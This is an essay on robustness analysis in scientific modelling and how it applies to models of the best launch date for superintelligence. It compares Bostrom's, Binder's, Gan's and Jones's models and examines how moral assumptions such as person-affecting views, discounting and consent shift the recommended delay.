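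Modellers should add complications one at a time, so that they can tell what each one does. In the mortality example, the whole shift from 9.4 to 13.6 years is due to the ages at which people die, because nothing else changed. If the modeller had added discounting in the same step, nobody could say how much each had contributed. Reutlinger and colleagues give an example from research on incomes. In the original model, pairs of people pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version lets them hold back some savings and fits the income data better, so the improvement comes from the savings.

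### Can comparing models teach anything about the world?

The mortality example compares one false model with another, and Sugden doubts that such comparisons alone can justify conclusions about the real world. Someone who replaces Schelling's squares with hexagons and still finds segregation has good reason to expect it on other boards, but still needs a reason to think that real cities behave like those boards.

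Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that Sugden takes the idea of a separate model world too literally. They see modelling as inference from assumptions to conclusions, aided by equations or a computer. They compare it to multiplying three-digit numbers, which most people need paper to do. Writing out the steps adds no information to the numbers, and a model likewise contains nothing beyond its assumptions.

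A modeller can still learn how far to trust the inference by replacing one false but convenient assumption with another. If the conclusion stays the same, it is less likely to be a by-product of either assumption, so it is reasonable to believe it more strongly even without new data. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen add that the replacement need not be more realistic, as long as it is false in a different way. They also argue that Sugden's account relies on such checks. People in real cities live above one another in blocks of flats, and Schelling's board is convincing only if differences like that do not affect the result.

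In their reply, Kuorikoski and Lehtinen accept that comparing models is useless if all the assumptions are unrealistic, because the support for a conclusion has to come from the substantial assumptions, those meant to describe the causal mechanism. This limit matters a great deal for timing models. The assumption that people die while they wait for a launch is as well supported as an assumption can be, but the assumption that each year of waiting removes a tenth of the launch risk is a guess, even if a hundred models share it.

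## When does agreement among unrealistic models support a conclusion?

When models that differ in many of their assumptions reach the same conclusion, many scientists take that as a reason to believe it. Checking whether a result holds across such models is called robustness analysis, and philosophers disagree about how much it can establish. The disagreement matters for timing models because there is so little data on AI launches that agreement between models may be most of the support a result has.

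### Independent lies

Robustness analysis takes its slogan from Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If the models all lead to similar results, those results probably come from the shared assumption and not from any one simplification.

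In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements. Although a long chain of reasoning is weaker than its weakest link, several separate lines of reasoning that reach the same conclusion support it better than the best of them would alone. For example, physicists became confident that molecules exist partly because very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Wimsatt also warned that agreement can be misleading. Many models of evolution implied that natural selection between groups has no effect, but he traced this result to a hidden assumption they all shared.

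In 2006, Michael Weisberg turned robustness analysis into a four-step procedure. The modeller checks whether a set of models gives the same result, looks for a structure they share, and states a "robust theorem" that the structure produces the result, other things being equal. Finally, the modeller finds out which conditions would break that connection. Weisberg thought the procedure could identify a robust theorem but not confirm it. Confirmation had to come from whatever justifies scientists in using that kind of mathematics for such systems.

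### Three ways to vary a model

The standard example is the predator-prey model of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\gamma y+\delta xy.$$

Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$, and predators die at rate $\gamma$. The terms with $xy$ describe meetings between the two, which leave fewer prey and more predators. Both populations are steady when $x=\gamma/\delta$ and $y=\alpha/\beta$.

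Suppose a pesticide kills both species at an extra rate $k$. This lowers $\alpha$ to $\alpha-k$ and raises $\gamma$ to $\gamma+k$. The steady number of prey therefore rises to $(\gamma+k)/\delta$, even though the pesticide kills prey too, and the steady number of predators falls to $(\alpha-k)/\beta$. This result is called the Volterra principle. Fishing also kills both species, so the principle offered an explanation for why the share of predatory fish in the Adriatic grew during the First World War, when there was much less fishing.

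Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman examined three types of robustness in this model in 2008:

- **Parameter robustness** means that a result holds when the numbers in the equations change. The Volterra principle holds for any positive values of the four constants, as long as $k$ is smaller than $\alpha$.
- **Structural robustness** means that a result holds when the modeller changes what the model includes, for example by limiting the food available to the prey.
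- **Representational robustness** means that a result holds in a different kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the equations for whole populations with a computer simulation of individual animals, and the principle still held.

Most published checks of timing models test only parameter robustness. Bostrom's table of best delays, for example, covers many starting risks and rates of safety progress, but every entry comes from the same equation, so adding more entries would not reveal whether the equation has the wrong form.

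### Which false assumptions matter

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) defends testing theoretical models for derivational robustness. A result is derivationally robust if it still follows when the modeller replaces some assumptions with others. The paper argues that the value of a test depends on which kind of assumption the modeller replaces.

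They distinguish two other kinds of assumption besides the substantial ones about the causal mechanism. Galilean assumptions leave out a factor known to matter, so that the modeller can study the mechanism alone. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics solvable. They are usually false, and the modeller hopes that this doesn't affect the result.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one place. It has two identical regions, with farm workers who cannot move and factory workers who can. One substantial assumption is that manufactured goods are costly to ship. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fixed share of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. In the model, factories cluster in one region if shipping is cheap, large-scale production is efficient and firms have enough market power.

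Goods don't melt in transit, so later economists replaced that assumption with a shipping cost that rises in a straight line. They also changed the formula for consumers' tastes so that the strength of demand's response to price varies with the price, whereas in Krugman's model it is constant. The new assumptions were no more realistic than Krugman's, but they were false in a different way. Factories still clustered under the same conditions, which makes it more likely that the clustering depends on shipping being costly and not on the melting.

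If the clustering had disappeared without melting goods, economists would have had reason to worry. No independent evidence supports that assumption, so a result that depends on it may be a by-product of the mathematics. A result that fails when a Galilean assumption changes is less worrying. Krugman had assumed that farm goods cost nothing to ship. When economists added a cost for shipping them, they found that factories could stay spread out even if manufactured goods were cheap to move. They had discovered that the cost of shipping farm goods also affects where factories locate, and Krugman's result still held where that cost was low.

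The assumption of melting goods also combines a realistic idea, that shipping is costly, with a convenient formula for the cost. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that modellers often cannot tell in advance which part of such an assumption matters, and that a failed test may lead them to reclassify it. Their idea of independence is modest, since the models can have a great deal in common as long as the modeller has no reason to expect two of the false assumptions to cause the same error.

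### Agreement without new data

Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree only because of what they have in common. If at least one model in a set is true, anything that all of them imply is also true. But scientists usually know that every model is false, or do not know whether any is true, and in either case agreement does not guarantee that the result is true.

Kuorikoski and colleagues accept the logic but reply that it treats each model as wholly true or wholly false. A model's assumption that goods melt in transit can be false while its assumption that shipping is costly is true. An economist who is confident about shipping costs should become more confident in the result on learning that it does not depend on the melting assumption, even without new data. Like the earlier reply to Sugden, this argument works only if there is some reason to believe the substantial assumptions.

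Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that some false assumptions always remain, and that the result might depend on one of them. They cited Henry Horn's model of how one kind of tree replaces another in a forest. Horn had checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but not several other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis can suggest causes but not confirm them.

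Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model contains some false assumptions. If that disqualified a model, one with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They agree that one check like Horn's is not enough and say that confidence should grow gradually as more assumptions are tested. This is a good answer to the demand for perfection, but it also means that one or two tests add little support to a result.

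Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubt that the alternative assumptions are independent, since modellers may take them all from the same toolbox and keep those that work. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that although one modeller may want a result to survive, rivals have an incentive to show that it is fragile. They concede that robustness analysis will not help if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

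Chiara Lisciandra argued in 2017 that replacing a tractability assumption often forces other changes to the mathematics, so the modeller is comparing two different models and cannot isolate the effect of the replacement. Ryan O'Loughlin and Dan Li answered in 2022 that the mathematics can change as long as both versions represent the same part of the world. The later clustering model, for example, used new formulas for both transport and tastes, but shipping was still costly. Their answer is most convincing when the result holds in both versions, because then none of the changes mattered, unless two errors cancelled out. If the result fails in the new version, the modeller still has to find out which change was responsible.

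### Scales, pollen and witnesses

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that people trust agreement among models because they think of models as measuring instruments. If several scales from different makers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, the person's actual weight would explain the agreement, because it causes every reading. Otherwise, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all the scales to be wrong in the same way. A model's result has no similar causal connection to the world, since real factories do not cause an equation to imply that factories cluster.

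She then examines the claim by Kuorikoski and colleagues that the results of different models can be probabilistically independent. This would mean that, given that the result is true, learning that one model implies it does not change the probability that another model does. That is plausible for scales, but someone who learns that one predator-prey model implies the Volterra principle will expect the same of the next, because the two models share a core.

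Harris also considers a weaker version of the claim, which assumes that the core causes the result. Even then, most models share some tractability assumptions, so one model's result is still evidence about the next. Where their assumptions differ, perhaps only one is a good approximation, in which case the first model's success is a reason to expect the second to fail. She concludes that independence can justify robustness analysis in few cases, if any.

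Corey Dethier argued in 2022 that agreement among models supports a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments, because probability theory does not distinguish between sources of evidence. That may be right in principle, but applying it requires a reason to think the models would have produced a different result if the hypothesis were false. We have such a reason for a scale, because its reading depends on the weight of the object. A timing model, however, would produce the same date whether or not the modeler's guess about safety research was correct.

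Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account does not require independence. On his view, a new test supports a hypothesis if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Moving molecules could explain this, but so could a sexual drive in the pollen. Scientists could rule out the sexual drive once they saw the same motion in inorganic particles. Similarly, replacing an assumption in a model can rule out the explanation that this assumption produced the result.

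Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account fails for an important group of cases, in which models make incompatible assumptions and scientists want to know whether their shared result is true of the world. Her example is two climate models that represent clouds differently but both imply that the planet is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide. Even if the planet is highly sensitive, that alone cannot explain why the models agree. The explanation must also include the fact that both models are adequate for the question, and not just by luck.

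A scientist might think that at most one of the cloud schemes can be adequate, which rules out this explanation. Or she might think that the choice of scheme makes no difference, in which case she already knew the models would agree and learns nothing when they do. Harris argues that a scientist who is unsure between these views is no better off. This is doubtful, because she gives some probability to the idea that the first cloud scheme produced the result, and the second model's agreement can rule that out. But she directly learns only that the choice between these schemes did not matter. How much this tells her about the climate depends on how far she trusts the rest of the models.

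Harris mentions another way agreement could support a conclusion. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. The more people independently name the same suspect, the more likely the witness is among them. Likewise, a larger set of models may be more likely to include an adequate one. But this argument requires some idea of what an adequate model would look like and whether the set covers the main possibilities. Nobody has a well-tested model of the launch of superintelligence to use as a guide.

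### How data can support a result indirectly

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen tries to answer these objections with two rules. If a result follows from a new combination of assumptions, a modeller may become more confident that it depends on those assumptions. If it follows without a particular assumption, the modeller should become less confident that it depends on that assumption. Lehtinen points out that Harris uses the first rule in her own objection when she expects a second model to give the same result as the first because they share a core.

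When replacing an assumption doesn't change the result, how much modellers learn depends on how seriously they suspected that the assumption mattered. If they all thought it harmless, they learn almost nothing from replacing it. Lehtinen uses this point against Schupbach, whose proof requires the new result to be nearly certain if the hypothesis is true. That requirement would make sense only if modellers already expected the changed assumption to be irrelevant.

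McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that such accounts treat a logical truth as if it were evidence. A perfect reasoner would already know everything that a set of assumptions implies, so would learn nothing by deriving it. Lehtinen accepts this but points out that real modellers often do not know whether a result follows until they have worked it out.

Agreement alone increases confidence only that the core produces the result. Lehtinen explains how data can add indirect support. Climate models derive both the warming already observed and the warming still to come from rising carbon dioxide. If both results depend on the same core, the match with past temperatures also supports the forecast. Both results must be robust, because otherwise different parts of a model might produce the past and future temperatures. When modellers leave out the added carbon dioxide, the models do not reproduce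 the observed warming of about 1°C. Lehtinen claims only that robustness increases support, and says that the support "may never be very strong".

In timing models, death records can support the claim that waiting leads to deaths, but there is no comparable evidence for the claim that safety research lowers launch risk.

### Sorting the assumptions of the basic timing model

The three kinds of assumption help show which changes to Bostrom's basic model should worry a reader. The table sorts the main assumptions by kind, except for the moral premise in the last row, which fits none of them.

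| Assumption | Kind | What it means if changing the assumption changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| People die while they wait; research lowers launch risk; a successful launch greatly extends life | Substantial | The result depends on the mechanism, so the evidence for the mechanism matters |
| No rival launches first; AI already in use causes no catastrophe during the wait | Galilean | The missing factor matters and may belong in a fuller model |
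| The death rate is constant; launch risk falls by the same proportion every year | Tractability | The result may be a by-product of the mathematics |
| The best date is the one that gives people alive today the most expected life-years | None (moral premise) | People with different values may prefer different dates |

The exact launch date depends partly on an assumption made for mathematical convenience, so it fails the test that Kuorikoski and colleagues consider most important. Replacing the constant death rate with a fixed age of death moved the date by more than four years, though neither assumption is part of the mechanism.

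The claim that people with higher death rates should prefer an earlier launch is much more robust, because it holds however launch risk changes over time. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that a modeller can replace a specific assumption with a more general one that includes it. This is more informative than trying a second formula, because it shows that the conclusion does not depend on the first formula.

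Like Krugman's melting goods, the assumption that launch risk falls by the same proportion every year combines a substantial claim, that research makes a launch safer, with a convenient curve. Trying other falling curves tests only the curve. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists war and a hardware overhang (a surplus of computing power that could allow a sudden jump in AI abilities) as factors that could increase AI risk. If these became more likely during a delay, launch risk might rise, in which case every model with a falling curve would be wrong in the same way.

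Some assumptions are hard to classify. Assuming a single launch leaves out the dangers and lessons of gradual deployment, which makes the assumption Galilean, but it also simplifies the mathematics by leaving only one date to solve for. Harris doubts that the line between the two kinds is clear, and gives the example of predators that can eat without limit. This looks like a Galilean assumption, but a principle that applies only to such animals is not about real ones. The same worry applies to assuming a planner who can hold back every AI developer in the world.

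The moral premise does not describe a cause, so it is not substantial, and its main purpose is not to simplify the mathematics. Leaving out future people is not a Galilean assumption either. A Galilean assumption says that some influence is absent, and removing it makes the model more realistic. Including future people in the objective changes what the planner is trying to achieve, but does not make the model describe the world more accurately.

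Robustness therefore means something different for moral premises. If two objectives lead to the same date, their agreement is not evidence that either is morally right, but it does allow people who disagree about the objectives to support the same plan. For example, two trustees may disagree about whether a school fund should benefit current or future pupils and still both vote to repair the roof. If the objectives lead to different dates, the mathematics is not necessarily wrong.

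An objective can still contain tractability assumptions. Someone may believe that extra years of life gradually become less valuable but have no view about the exact curve, so the modeller picks a convenient one. Trying another curve with the same general shape is an ordinary robustness test, whereas giving no weight to years beyond a normal lifespan would be a different moral view.

### How independent are the timing models?

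Gan's, Binder's and Bostrom's models all weigh the safety gained by waiting against the danger during the wait. Gan says the condition for a month of delay to be worthwhile is the one in the other two models, adapted to a pause with its own amount of safety research, so Gan's agreement with them is not independent.

In Gan's version, a short delay lowers the risk of catastrophe if

$$sA>w.$$

Here $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, $s$ is the proportion by which a month of research reduces it, and $w$ is the monthly hazard while development stands still. The chance of surviving the hazard ahead is $e^{-A}$, so research raises that chance at a proportional rate of $sA$ per month. Binder's condition, $rp/(1-p)>m_0$, compares the same two rates, and Bostrom's adds only the life people enjoy during the wait.

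Research removes a constant proportion of the hazard in Gan's model and of the probability in Binder's. This difference in a tractability assumption has only a small effect on the risk threshold. If the hazard of waiting is 2.5 percent a year and research removes 10 percent a year, the threshold is 19.2 percent with Binder's formula and 21.1 percent with Gan's form of safety progress. However, both versions assume that research makes AI safer at a steady rate.

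When models share sources, their agreement does not provide separate reasons to trust a conclusion. Several timing models are connected in this way. Bostrom discusses Binder's model, and Gan uses the condition from both and takes the distinction between state and step hazard from Bostrom's earlier work. McAleese makes a related comparison in words and concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. In Binder's formula, that is true only if safety research makes progress.

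Gan's numbers are not independent evidence either, because they come from the AI Futures Project's judgments that AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and that strict safety rules could cut this to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to produce that reduction. This figure is what the judgments imply under that assumption, and Gan says such numbers are not estimates. Citing it as evidence that safety research is productive would be circular.

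The models differ in what makes waiting dangerous. The danger is ordinary death in Bostrom's model, extinction from other causes in Binder's, and the AI already in use in Gan's. This difference affects whether there is a best length of delay. In Bostrom's and Binder's models, safety research does not reduce the danger of waiting, so the gains from more research eventually become too small to justify waiting longer.

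In Gan's model, research also makes the existing AI safer, so the danger of waiting falls at the same rate as the danger ahead. Gan's formula assumes that development continues after a pause exactly as it would have without one. It therefore implies that if a pause lowers the risk at all, a longer pause lowers it further. Any reason to end the pause must come from other considerations, such as a rival catching up or customers waiting for better services. All three models share the rule that waiting is worthwhile while the safety gain exceeds the danger of waiting, but they don't all imply that there is a best date.

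Jones's model is more independent because its yearly risk is constant and research does not reduce it. But it addresses a different question, so its results can't be used to confirm or contradict a launch date from the other models. A better test would be a model that also produces a launch date but uses a different assumption about what safety research achieves, ideally one based on measurements.

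## How far do moral assumptions change the recommended date?

Changing whose interests count can move the best launch date by decades, while changing most other moral assumptions moves it by a few years. With a starting risk of 20 percent and yearly safety progress of 10 percent, the best wait was eight months for a planner who counts only the life-years of people alive today, and 29 years for one who counts only humanity's long-term future.

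### Who counts

Bostrom has written from two moral standpoints. In his 2026 model, about 2.5 percent of the people the planner is trying to help die during each year of waiting. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view, on which those deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake, and argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1 percent of it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

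The person-affecting view starts from the idea that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone. *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, 2009) says that this idea has strong intuitive appeal. It might also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the implication of classical utilitarianism that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one.

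Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, defends a version of the view by asking whether any particular person could object, out of self-interest, to an act. A drowning stranger could object to being left in the water, but if someone declines to press a button that would create a happy person, Eve, without making anyone else worse off, Eve never exists and so cannot object. *A Non Identity Dilemma for Person Affecting Views* compares declining to create a person to a victimless crime, which may not be a crime.

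The same paper gives the main reason to doubt this. Future lives could contain everything that makes our lives valuable, such as joy, knowledge and loving relationships. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) describes a case in which everyone alive becomes sterile and humanity dies out peacefully. Most people would see this as a disaster, even though it kills nobody.

The paper also appeals to the non-identity problem, which is that our choices affect who is born. A ten-year pause in AI would change careers, marriages and the timing of pregnancies, so within a few generations different people would be born. If they were worse off than the people who would have lived without the pause, none of them could complain, because they would not exist without it. A strict person-affecting view therefore has trouble explaining why the pause would be a mistake.

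The case of Eve is most convincing when only one extra person is at stake, and mass sterility is the stronger case when the whole human future is. The person-affecting view is therefore weakest on extinction, the outcome that matters most in a timing model. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that if every past generation had used his objective, each would have had reason to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies.

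### Growth against extinction

Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the sake of higher consumption. In his simpler model, society chooses the number of years, $T$, to run a dangerous AI. Consumption grows at rate $g$ while the AI runs, and the yearly hazard of extinction is $\delta$. To keep the mathematics short, he lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being of the survivors:

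$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right).$$

Here $c_0$ is consumption today and $u$ is the well-being it brings, with death set at zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply everything equally, so they do not affect the answer.

Running the AI a little longer brings more consumption but puts all well-being at risk. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

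The left side, $v$, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6 today. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

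With logarithmic utility, $v$ rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. For $v$ to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must therefore grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. This is why the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Jones writes curvature as $\gamma$, where a value of 1 gives logarithmic utility. When $\gamma$ is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and well-being has a ceiling. As people get richer, they lose more by dying and gain less from further growth. If $c$ is consumption and today's level is 1, the value of a year of life is $7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. When $\gamma$ is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a risk of about 2 percent.

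The answer also depends on the hazard. At 2 percent a year, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below 6, so society should switch the AI off at once under all three curvatures. A lower yearly hazard can increase the total risk a planner should accept. At half a percent a year, the formula implies that a planner with logarithmic utility should run the AI for 140 years, which brings the total risk to 50 percent. When $\gamma$ is 2, the total risk the planner accepts never exceeds about 5.4 percent, however small the yearly hazard.

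Even people with the same curvature $\gamma$ can disagree, because poorer people gain more from growth. With a $\gamma$ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would accept the 2 percent hazard that the average American rejects.

### When AI also saves lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time extinction risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting the AI is better than never adopting it.

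| Curvature ($\gamma$) | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and average life of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little risk. Longer life can justify more because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If future well-being is also discounted by 1 percent a year, halving the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the total discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. The future is then worth a third more, which alone justifies an extinction risk of 25 percent. This is why the last column stays above 25 percent even when people care very little about extra consumption.

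Jones's planner counts people who have not been born yet. If AI brings only wealth, discounting the future much less makes the planner more cautious, lowering the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with a $\gamma$ of 2 and infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

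The model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, as Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison does, so these figures do not mean that a planner who cares about the far future should launch at a 91 percent risk. A planner who barely discounts the future loses very little by waiting a few decades, and Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further.

### Discounting, quality and extra years

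Bostrom's moral variants keep the person-affecting objective and change how much a year of life is worth. The changes in the first four rows of the table are cumulative, and the last row gives the impersonal result for comparison. All rows assume safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Objective | Launch risk at the best date | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
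| Life-years of people alive today | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With discounting of 3 percent a year | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | None (launch at 20%) | 6.7 years |
| With curvature of 0.26 in life-years | 18 to 21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Humanity's long-term future, with an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

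Discounting makes the planner more cautious because most of the extra life after a launch lies centuries away and so counts for little. The effect is much larger when the only choice is to launch now or never. A 3 percent discount rate then lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

Assuming a better life after launch makes the recommended date earlier. As Bostrom points out, it can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon. With a 50 percent starting risk, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait by about two years if life after launch is no better than life now, but shortens it from 9.2 years to 6.7 if life after launch is twice as good. By Bostrom's formula, the effect reverses once life after launch is about a quarter better. Anyone who reports that discounting favours delay should therefore also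 report the assumed quality of life after launch.

Bostrom takes his middle value for curvature in life-years, 0.26, from health economics studies, which find that the value of a lifespan rises roughly with its length to the power 0.74. Doubling a person's remaining years then makes them worth only 1.67 times as much. A person with these preferences would accept a bet between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately only if the chance of winning were above 60 percent.

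Varying the curvature across Bostrom's range, from 0.15 to 0.35, has a modest effect at this rate of safety progress. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait ranges from 7.7 to 9 years. The shape of the curve can matter more when progress is slower. Bostrom compares the power curve with an exponential curve that matches it at the scale of the post-launch prize. Switching to the exponential curve shortens the best wait only from 8.4 to 7.4 years at 10 percent yearly progress, but from 4.4 years to an immediate launch at 1 percent. Bostrom prefers the power curve because it usually fits the data better, but those data concern ordinary lifespans, and nobody has yet had to decide how much a second or third century of life is worth.

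### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. The poor and sick have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of the old and sick will die during a long wait.

Bostrom doesn't say how much giving extra weight to the worse-off would shorten the wait, but we can calculate it with his basic model. Suppose that half the population has 20 years left on average and the other half has 60, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress in reducing it. The best wait is 4.3 years for the first, worse-off half and 12.7 years for the second. If everyone's life-years count equally, the best compromise is 7.7 years. If the worse-off half's life-years count three times as much, it falls to 5.8 years. No amount of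 extra weight can bring it below 4.3 years, because an earlier launch would be worse for that half too.

Giving more weight to people who are worse off can make the launch earlier or later, depending on how the planner decides who is worse off. If it is people with fewer years left, the old get more weight and the launch comes earlier. If it is people who have lived fewer years, the young get more weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second measure using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger patient has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years.

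### Is seventy years enough?

Some people think it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. Bostrom thinks this view would make the best launch date significantly later, because a launch puts the young at risk of missing a full life and offers the old very little.

Suppose again that everyone dies at 80 and that the population is spread evenly over all ages. If years after 70 have no value, as on the full-cup view, and life after launch is no better than now, a launch benefits nobody, so no risk is acceptable. If life would be twice as good, launching now is better than never launching as long as the risk is below 50 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the best wait is then about 13 years, almost the same as when all later years count. If life would be ten times as good, the best wait falls to about eight years, because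 people lose years that could have been much better while they wait and cannot make up for them after 70. Adopting the full-cup view therefore delays a launch only if the expected improvement in the quality of life is small.

Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that people find it attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which a successful launch might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others assume, but weaker evidence about whether they would want several more centuries.

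### What people want besides more life

Even people who care only about those now alive may object to measuring their interests in life-years. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a comment on Bostrom's paper, arguing that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and want to live in a world they can understand. The model's objective includes none of this. Häggström adds that ordinary people would probably find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

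Bostrom replies that concern for relatives has little overall effect, because people's love for their parents favours an early launch while their love for their children favours a late one. He adds that AI could help people understand the world, since most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He has more difficulty answering the wish that humanity should survive, which he says belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk.

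Readers of the paper also disagreed about how strong that wish is. One pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present comforts and leave large debts to later generations. Another reader cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But the survey compared extinction with disasters that would leave some survivors, so it does not show indifference to extinction.

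Suppose we change Bostrom's basic model slightly so that each person also wants humanity to survive the launch, whether or not they live to see it. If humanity's survival is worth as much to them as 140 years of their own life, the best wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to 17 months. If it is worth 1,400 years, the best wait is seven years. This calculation doesn't count future people directly, so a person-affecting view that respects what people want can recommend a much later date than one that counts only their life-years.

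Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks building superintelligence should require the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit similarly complains that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answers that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the options. He also expects that whatever process decides the matter in practice will not be fully legitimate.

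His answer is reasonable, but the date that maximizes total life-years may not be the one most people would choose. In the population where everyone dies at 80, that date is 13.6 years away if the starting risk is 50 percent. About four in five people would be better off if the launch came a year later, because they are certain to live that long and the launch would be safer. Total life-years are nevertheless higher with the earlier date, because about one person in 80 would die during the extra year and each would lose more than a thousand expected years. Real people do not know when they will die, so the disagreement would be less extreme. A majority vote would still tend to favour the young, and a planner who seeks consent has to decide what is owed to the minority who would die before a later launch.

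### Acting without knowing which view is right

A planner who is unsure about these moral questions still has to choose a date. One method is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The planner estimates how likely each moral view is to be correct, scores every launch date by each view, and picks the date with the highest probability-weighted average score.

The difficulty is putting the scores on a common scale. Take the two planners from the start of this section, with a starting risk of 20 percent:

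| Wait | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance of a good long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,120 years | 81% |
| 11 years | 1,010 years | 93% |
| 29 years | 690 years | 96% |

Suppose the best date under each view scores 1 on that view and 0 on the other. If the two views are equally likely to be correct, the best date overall is about 11 years away. If the planner instead counts lives, trillions of possible future people outweigh the eight billion now alive, and even a 1 percent probability that the impersonal view is correct moves the best date to nearly 29 years away. Some philosophers accept this result, while others take it as a sign that counting lives is the wrong way to compare the views.

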